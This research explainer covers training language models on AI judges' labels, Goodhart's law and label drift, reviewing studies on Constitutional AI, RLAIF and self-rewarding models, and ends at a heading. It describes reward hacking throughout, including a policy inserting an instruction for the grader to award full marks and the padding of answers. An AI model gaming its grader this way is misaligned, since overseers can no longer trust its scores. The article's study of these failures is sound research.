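# Training on a model's own judgements: whether self-generated labels drift from the intended objective

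## How a model's own judgements become a training signal, and what Goodhart's law says about them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it towards the answers they want. The best-known method for post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

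Training on a model's own judgements replaces human graders with a language model, often the one being trained. The model grades responses or picks the better of two, and the training procedure treats its verdict as if a person had given it. This is now ordinary practice. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for one common kind of preference training consist of comparisons in which a leading model rated other models' outputs. It is much less clear whether such labels still track what the developers wanted after many rounds of training against them.

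### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, gives each a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The true objective is what the designers want, such as correct answers or responses that people would approve of on reflection. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises instead. A judge is a model whose verdict is used as that score.

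A raw score means little without a comparison, so many current methods, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), use a group baseline. The trainer samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, often dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

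A label can also be a comparison. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference. The loss depends only on how much more the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference, than that of the rejected one, and it falls as this margin grows. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one's falling further. The probability they lose has to go to responses outside the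 pair, which no judge has compared.

Both methods can aim at the same target: a high expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. This subtraction is the KL penalty. The policy that solves the problem exactly has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the judge gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Training then multiplies the odds of any accepted response relative to any rejected one by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Wrong answers that the judge accepts get the same multiplier as right answers that it accepts.

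The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, regardless of whether the direction is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty's strength while optimising language models against learned reward models. They found that it acted much like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

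### One round on one prompt

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

1. The policy produces four responses, each with its working. Two arrive at 408. One arrives at 398 after neat, confident working, and one arrives at 448 after an obvious slip.
2. The judge reads each response and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It accepts both answers of 408, rejects 448, and wrongly accepts 398.
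3. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The three accepted responses each get a credit of +0.25 and the rejected one gets −0.75.
4. The update makes all three accepted responses more likely, the wrong one included. A DPO trainer would pair an accepted response with the rejected one, and if it chose at random it would hold up 398 as the model answer one time in three.
5. The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts, and the trainer starts again from the first step.

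Each verdict in the second step is a pseudo-label, an answer or preference that a model produced and that training treats as ground truth. One mistaken pseudo-label does little harm. A real run covers thousands of prompts, and if the judge's errors are scattered, they push the weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Errors that share a feature are more dangerous because they push the weights in the same direction. If the judge tends to accept neat, confident working regardless of the result, every prompt in the batch pushes the policy towards that style, and the policy produces more of it in the next round.

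Lambert mentions that GPT-4, once widely used as a judge, favoured longer responses and responses resembling its own. The second bias matters particularly when a model judges its own responses.

The loop does not specify where the judge comes from. One option is a frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so it gives a particular response the same grade in every round, apart from any randomness in the grading. Another is a co-trained judge, which shares its weights with the policy. The same network writes the answers and, under a different instruction, grades them, so every update to the policy also updates the judge.

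The third arrangement needs no verdict, because the trainer computes the reward from the policy's own samples. The trainer may reward agreement, using the most common final answer among the samples as the pseudo-label. In the example, 408 appears twice and the other answers once each, so agreement would have labelled all four responses correctly. If 398 had been the most common answer, the same rule would have penalised every correct response. The trainer may instead reward confidence, which is the probability the policy assigns to its own response. Both methods concentrate probability on answers the model was already likely to give, an effect known as sharpening.

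### Why self-judging might work

The usual reasons for training on a model's judgements are that human judgements are expensive and sometimes hard to get. Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers in their experiments. For some tasks, more money does not solve the problem, because few people can check a long proof in a specialised field and an open-ended request may have no reference answer. One recent approach is the rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt, which a model judge uses to mark each response. Lambert dates the growing role of such feedback to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond problems whose answers a program can verify.

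Training on a model's own judgements helps only if the model can judge better than it can answer. The method relies on the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking a solution is easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that only sometimes finds the factors could still recognise them reliably, and its judgements would then contain information that its average answer lacks.

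A little arithmetic shows how much of a gap the loop needs. Let the policy be correct with probability p, and let the judge accept a fraction t of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The second fraction is the judge's false-positive rate. Among accepted answers, the share that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Even quite a poor judge can be useful, because the share of accepted answers that are correct is larger than p, the share of all answers that are correct, whenever the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate (t) than incorrect ones (f). With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, compared with two fifths of all answers, so training on the accepted ones should help.

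The condition can stop holding during training, because f depends on which wrong answers the policy produces. If training shifts the policy towards wrong answers that the judge finds hard to reject, and f rises to 0.95 while p and t stay the same, the share of correct answers among the accepted ones drops to about 39%. That is slightly below the 40% the policy achieves unaided, so selection by the judge now does harm. The gap can also be absent from the start. On a question of historical fact, the false belief that led the model to a wrong date will often lead it to approve that date, and reading the answer carefully will not expose the error.

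### Goodhart's law

The general name for this kind of failure, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to the account McIntyre (2000) quotes, this happened in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset when a regulator starts to target the old ones. The best-known version, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, is a later and broader restatement, which McIntyre credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed Keith Hoskin.

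Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the slogan. All four have counterparts in AI feedback:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses the luckiest error. The essay that a judge grades highest out of sixteen is probably good, and probably also one that the judge overrated.
- Extremal: optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. A judge has learned from ordinary responses that longer ones tend to be better, and the policy moves on to responses of a length where that no longer holds.
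- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal alone. Informative answers tend to be long, so the judge rewards length and the policy pads.
- Adversarial: an agent with other goals works on the proxy. A policy inserts a sentence into its answer telling the grader to award full marks.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise: the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest kind to overcome, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. The two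 claims are compatible. Discounting corrects the estimate of how good the winning response is, but the response with the highest score still has the highest expected true reward, so in this model more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, and shows how the effect of optimising the proxy depends on how common very large errors are. Normally distributed errors give only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and picking the highest-scoring responses does harm. An average error rate measured on ordinary responses does not reveal this problem, because the damage comes from rare large errors that optimisation selects for.

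Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall as optimisation continued, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. They considered their 2022 models too weak for the adversarial mechanism and warned against extrapolating from their results to systems capable of it. The boundary between the two mechanisms is blurry, because a policy can use trial and error to find a phrase that the judge overrates, without having anything one would call a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effect" is a closer match for this case, since the regulator creates the incentive and the agent finds an easier way to earn the reward. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

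Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, using small simulated environments such as grid mazes and random decision trees. They drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward to make proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage should not be carried over to language models, whose judges learn from data and whose space of possible responses is vastly larger. Still, the result qualifies Goodhart's law, since heavy optimisation of an imperfect proxy often caused no such drop.

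### Exploitation and label drift

The four mechanisms mostly assume that the measure stays fixed while the world changes. In self-judged training the measure can also change, which makes two kinds of drift possible.

A hypothetical judge that grades proofs wrongly accepts 95% of flawed proofs that end with the words "as required" and 20% of other flawed proofs. In round one, 5% of the policy's flawed proofs end that way, and the judge's overall false-positive rate is about 24%. By round five, 80% of them do, and the false-positive rate has risen to 80%, although the judge has not changed. This is exploitation, in which the policy finds responses that the judge wrongly scores high.

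Label drift occurs when a model's judgement of the same text changes because its weights have changed. For example, the judge might reject a stored proof with a missing step in round one, then accept the identical text in round five. This can happen even if training never directly rewarded leniency. The same weights write and judge proofs, so updates that change how the network writes them can also change how it judges them. The closest of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases is metric manipulation, which they illustrate with a teacher who changes students' grades without changing what the students have learned.

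When the judge is frozen, the policy can exploit its errors but cannot cause its labels to drift, and re-grading a stored set of responses after each round would confirm that the labels have not changed. When the judge is trained alongside the policy, the same check can detect label drift, but it cannot show whether the judge has become better or worse. When the reward is agreement among the policy's own answers, exploitation and label drift occur together, because the policy can increase its reward by converging on a single answer, which also determines the pseudo-label.

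Repeating the loop encourages the policy to exploit the judge's errors and, if the judge is trained too, changes the judge. With one fixed batch of labels, training can only exploit judging errors that happen to be in the batch. When each round samples from the updated policy, a feature that the judge wrongly rewarded appears more often and is rewarded again. A co-trained judge also has different weights each round, partly because of the responses that exploited it in the previous round. The KL penalty may offer less protection than it appears to, because if each round uses the latest model as its new reference, the penalty limits the change within a round but not the total change across rounds.

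### What would count as evidence of drift

A rising proxy reward shows only that the optimiser is working. Detecting drift requires a second measure that is not used in training and is based on trusted labels, which come from people, reference answers or programs that the policy cannot influence. Drift is occurring if the proxy keeps rising while the trusted measure stays flat or falls. A sharp fall in the trusted measure while the proxy stays high is called collapse.

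When the trusted measure rises more slowly than the proxy, the case is weaker, because regressional error alone would produce that pattern in a run that is still improving. When the judge marks answers right or wrong, the simplest summary is the judge-truth gap, which is the rate at which the judge accepts answers minus the rate at which they are correct. In the earlier arithmetic, the judge accepted 54% of answers when 40% were correct. That gap of 14 points existed before any training on the judge's verdicts, so the change in the gap is more informative than its size. Even a gap of zero can mislead, because the judge's two kinds of error can cancel out. For example, a judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones will accept exactly 40% of all answers when 40% are correct.

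The second measurement must also be free of the biases that affect the first. If a judge that favours long answers supplies the reward, and a different model with the same preference runs the evaluation, padded answers will raise both scores. Human judgements can have the same problem. Gao and colleagues could measure the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. As an example of the second mismatch, they describe a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look, from the viewer's position, as though it were grasping a ball.

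## Feedback from a separate judge: Constitutional AI and reward models retrained in rounds

When the judge is separate and frozen, exploitation of the judge is the only kind of drift that can occur, so this setup is a useful baseline for self-judging. Researchers have also traced the decline in the true objective most precisely in this setup, because they could keep the judge fixed while the trained model changed.

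### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking responses as harmful. Their earlier assistants had learned to dodge sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who supplied the preference data had rewarded evasive answers. The researchers wanted the new assistant to engage with such questions and explain its objections. In place of human labels on harm, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

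The first stage starts from a model that was trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it usually complies with harmful requests.

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for the purpose.
2. An instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
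3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea.
4. The critique and the rewrite repeat until there are four revisions, with a principle drawn at random each time.

Bai and colleagues ran this procedure on about 183,000 prompts. People had written about 42,000 of them, and a language model had written the rest. They then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, leaving out the critique did not noticeably change the revisions' harmlessness scores, so the improvement did not depend much on accurate critiques.

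The second stage produces preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, typically a pretrained language model, then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better fits a randomly chosen principle. One such principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label, so a mild preference might be recorded as 0.7 to 0.3.

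The researchers mixed these AI comparisons, again about 183,000, with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They fitted a preference model (another name for a reward model) to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. People therefore still supplied the labels for helpfulness, which was half of the objective. The feedback model finished labelling before reinforcement learning began, and the policy never trained against it directly. During training, the preference model, which had learned to imitate the labels, judged the policy's responses.

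To check whether a language model could label harm, the researchers wrote 438 pairs of responses and ranked each pair themselves. Language models answering in a multiple-choice format were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The larger models were considerably more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning first.

When crowdworkers compared the finished assistants, they rated those trained on AI feedback as more harmless, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an engaged answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, which favoured AI feedback. The human labels used for training had been collected under earlier instructions that asked only for the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels probably rewarded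 evasion. Because the AI feedback followed principles written for the new objective and the human labels were collected for an older one, the result does not show that AI labels beat human labels collected for the same purpose.

### Over-training and what the researchers changed

If training went on too long, the policy became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts and added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to them. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model rejected the idea at length, then told the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting. A plausible explanation is that the less harmful response in the comparisons tended to contain more condemnation and more warmth, so the preference model scored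 both highly and reinforcement learning increased them.

The remedies the researchers describe all changed the labels, not the reinforcement learning. They rewrote some principles to discourage the choice of over-reactive or accusatory responses. They also drew from all 16 principles when labelling, which made the preference model more robust than using a single principle did, presumably because a quirk in one principle's wording then affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. Using graded probabilities as labels gave much better results than using 0 and 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, the reasoning usually settled on one option and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

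The usual formula for preference models explains why clamping has such a strong effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The preference model matches a label of p when its score difference is ln(p/(1−p)), which is about 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and about 0.41 for a label of 0.6. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of A over B by 99 for the 0.99 label and by 1.5 for the 0.6 label. Clamping cannot correct a wrong label, because it does not change which response the label favors, but it greatly reduces how much any one label shifts the policy.

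The evidence for these remedies is thin. Bai and colleagues describe the improvements as qualitative, and they noticed the problem by reading responses. Their numerical measure of harm would not have revealed it. They trained a separate model to predict crowdworkers' harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and by this measure the policies trained on AI feedback became steadily less harmful on 64 held-out prompts. A stock phrase of reassurance is harmless, so this score can keep improving while the quality of the answers, another part of the objective, declines.

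### AI labels compared with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Lee's team trained PaLM 2 XS, a small language model, against reward models built from either human labels or labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. PaLM 2 L was shown each pair of responses in both orders, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. Human evaluators then compared the resulting policies.

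| Human evaluators' preference | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback on these two tasks are not statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the model trained on human feedback and 64% from the starting model. Models trained on either kind of feedback wrote longer responses, which can sway evaluators, but both still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

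The labels were far from perfect. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, which Lee and colleagues compare with an estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the labeller, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy, agreed with people 62.7% of the time. Even so, evaluators preferred a policy trained on labels from a model of this size to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly worse than the 71% achieved with the large labeller. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which even quite a poor judge could help.

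Lee and colleagues also tested a setup close to self-judging, in which the labeller replaces the reward model. A reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes less accurate as the policy's responses change, a problem they call staleness. The labeller instead rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability the labeller gives to each. On helpful dialogue, the labeller was the checkpoint from which the policy started, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. The model improved under its own judgement, although the judging copy stayed frozen while the policy changed.

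On summarisation, evaluators preferred this direct method to a reward model trained on labels from an equally small labeller, by 60% to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct method avoids both staleness and the information lost when a reward model imitates the labeller. The experiment does not show whether one or both of these explain the result.

These figures all describe finished policies, so they don't measure how much further training could have gone before quality fell. A few oddities resemble the boilerplate in Constitutional AI. For example, several summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback ended with "How do I get over this?", even though the original post hadn't asked that. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality between the two kinds of feedback, but that is a small sample for detecting an occasional oddity.

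Both experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and they remain useful mainly because their judges stayed fixed. AI feedback has since spread well beyond labelling preference pairs. Lambert describes how the same judging infrastructure was later used for evaluation and then for rubric-based rewards. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) put Constitutional AI at the fixed end of a range of methods, since it applies one set of principles to every prompt. Newer methods write criteria for each prompt, and some revise the criteria or the evaluator while the policy trains. Shan and Shao warn that updating these alongside the policy risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

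### How the true reward rises and falls against a fixed judge

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true objective. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the resulting labels. They optimised policies against these proxies and scored the results with the gold model at each stage.

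They measured how far optimisation had gone by the distance

$$d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init})}$$

which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the model's weights. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n−1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of about 10 and a d of about 3.2. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve in each case:

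$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and each reward model. In both formulas, a sets how quickly the true reward would grow if its growth did not fade, and b sets how quickly that growth fades with distance.

For best-of-n, take a = 1 and b = 0.1. The true reward is d − 0.1d², which reaches its peak of 2.5 at d = 5. By d = 10 it is back to zero, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than the model's ordinary ones. The proxy score meanwhile keeps climbing, roughly in a straight line. If it gained 1.2 for each unit of d, it would read 6 at the peak and 12 at the point where all the true improvement had gone. (These numbers only illustrate the curve's shape. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion responses per prompt.)

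For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its value there is b times d. It returns to zero at e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the true reward peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10.3 and returns to zero at about d = 28. The coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable, since with b = 0.1, as in the best-of-n example, reinforcement learning would not peak until d was about 8,100. Distances are not comparable either, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of distance.

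Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit the data, and no theory implies them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the starting point. The best-of-n formula has more support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so the peak came later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. That is mildly reassuring about training a strong policy against a weak judge, but the comparison covered only two sizes of 2022 model.

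*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same set-up, explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a finite reward model to capture. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model corresponds to the gold model, and the preference model corresponds to the proxy that imperfectly copies it. Any disagreement between the feedback model and people is additional error that the curves do not include.

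### Relabelling in rounds

An obvious remedy for a stale reward model is to collect labels on the policy's latest responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this procedure without testing it. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model in every round. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the k contributions add up to

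$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

Iterating over k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the true reward. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 20, optimizing against a single reward model goes well past the peak and ends with a true reward of about 2.0, while four rounds of distance 5 would give about 10.3. Because the benefit grows with the logarithm of k, each additional round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

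Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marked the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, always from the same starting checkpoint.
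4. They optimised the policy against the new proxy for 6,000 steps and scored it with the gold model on 2,000 unseen instructions along the way.

They ran four rounds and, for nearly every configuration, repeated the procedure with eight random seeds. They also varied which rounds' labels the new proxy learned from, how they combined old and new proxies, and where the policy started each round.

Over-optimisation was severe in the first round, where the true score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a d of about 14). When the researchers pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint, each later round narrowed the gap between the proxy's and the gold model's scores, and the policy reached a higher true score at a given distance from the start. The gains shrank as the gap narrowed and had largely levelled off after three rounds.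 Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Pooling also gives the fourth proxy four times as many comparisons as the first, but the extra data explains only part of the improvement. Proxies trained only on the latest round's 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy and kept the true score positive at large KL divergences. These labels helped because they covered the responses the policy was currently giving.

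Combining the reward models helped less than pooling the labels. With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the proxies so far was no better than using the newest one alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling the labels.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions first moved closer together, then moved apart as the policy got further from its starting point. They moved apart fastest in round one. A good average score can therefore hide errors on the unusual responses that receive very high scores.

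### Restarts that failed to recover

The policy's starting point in each round mattered a lot. Restarting from the original checkpoint was the most robust option, although it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds except what the new labels preserve.

Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised in each of the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average true score that did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Matching runs that sampled labels from past rounds in the same way but restarted from the original checkpoint improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that prolonged optimisation had made the policy's responses so uniform that further training had little variety to select from.

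A compromise method started each round from weights between those at the start and end of the previous round. Its results improved steadily on average but did not match those of full restarts within four rounds, and it did not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most. It did better with the larger proxy, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match or overtake full restarts given more rounds.

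The failed restarts show that good labels can come too late. The gold model's labels for the damaged policy's responses were correct by definition, and the new proxy learned from them, but training against that proxy could no longer correct the policy. Resetting the policy is the safest remedy, but with a co-trained judge it would also undo whatever the judge had learned.

More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge either. Wolf and colleagues connect their procedure to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on the new responses yields the same reward model. Known results guarantee rapid convergence to a stable reward model only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since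 a slightly different reward can lead to a very different optimal policy.

### What the outside labeller contributed

The experiment was small, with a policy far weaker than current systems and a gold model that only stood in for people. It still isolates why iteration worked, which is that the gold model stayed the same throughout and never trained on the policy's outputs. If the policy found a style of response that one round's proxy overrated, the gold model compared examples of that style by the same standard as before at the start of the next round, and the new proxy learned to score it lower.

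If the proxy had labelled the new responses itself, it would have preferred the style it already overrated, and its successor would have learned the same preference from apparently fresh data. More rounds would have entrenched the error. A judge trained along with the model it judges carries this risk, unless some other process improves its judgement faster than the policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

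Bai and colleagues suggested an arrangement between these two, in which the preference model is repeatedly updated with new AI feedback on the policy's latest responses. This would fully automate the rounds. If the feedback model stayed frozen, it would serve as the gold model and could correct the preference model's errors in imitating it, but it would also repeat its own errors in every round. If it wrongly rated responses as more harmless because they contained stock reassurance, each new preference model would reproduce that error more accurately than the last. Retraining would then close the gap between the preference model and the feedback model without bringing the feedback model any closer to people's judgements.

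## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a judge trained along with the model it judges

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued for training the judge together with the policy. They reasoned that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, whereas a single network that both answers and grades might get better at both. They tested the idea on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

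### One network that answers and grades

The human data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked responses to prompts.

1. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 highly ranked human responses and 1,630 examples of grading. To produce the grading examples, a model trained on the responses alone wrote justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those whose scores matched the order of the human rankings. They called the resulting model M1.
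2. Another model, fixed throughout, wrote new prompts, and M1 wrote four responses to each.
3. M1 graded each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages became the chosen and rejected halves of a preference pair. The researchers discarded pairs with equal scores and kept 3,964.
5. DPO on these pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then repeated steps 2 to 4, and DPO on its 6,942 pairs produced M3.

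The paper counts three iterations, but the first only imitates human data. Two rounds trained on the model's own judgements.

The grading prompt adds one point for each of five qualities: relevance, coverage of a substantial part of the question, a useful answer to its basic elements, clear organisation in an assistant's voice, and expert tailoring to the user. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. The model trained on responses alone agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality as a multiple-choice question.

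People therefore influenced the judge through the seed data and the choice of prompt. When training stopped also depended on an outside model. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the newest responses with the previous checkpoint's on 253 prompts. This check may have ended training before the policy over-optimised, so the experiment does not show what the loop would do without it.

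### What each number shows

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The last two rows come from tests with reference answers.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
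| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 78.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% |

The win rate doubled, but responses became 2.3 times as long, and the model's own judge may share GPT-4's preference for long responses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three of the authors judged each pair of responses, and later models beat the baseline by larger margins. That is better evidence of real improvement, although the sample is small and long responses can sway people too.

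The most encouraging figure is the judge's agreement with human rankings, which the researchers measured on a held-out set of human-written responses that stayed fixed as the policy changed. The judge's labels did drift, but on this set they moved closer to the human rankings. The set cannot reveal exploitation of the judge, however, because human-written responses do not contain the new phrasings that M3 has learned to produce. Most of the improvement in agreement also came from the human-ranked grading examples, which raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added three points.

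Scores fell between M1 and M3 on seven of the nine benchmarks with reference answers, though Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. The win rate can therefore double while factual and mathematical accuracy slips, so it is a poor guide to the whole of the true objective. However, the declines do not show that the judge misled the policy. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts did not cover these skills, and several of the tests take the multiple-choice option with the highest probability as the model's answer, which is quite different from having it write a helpful response.

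### Training the judge to judge

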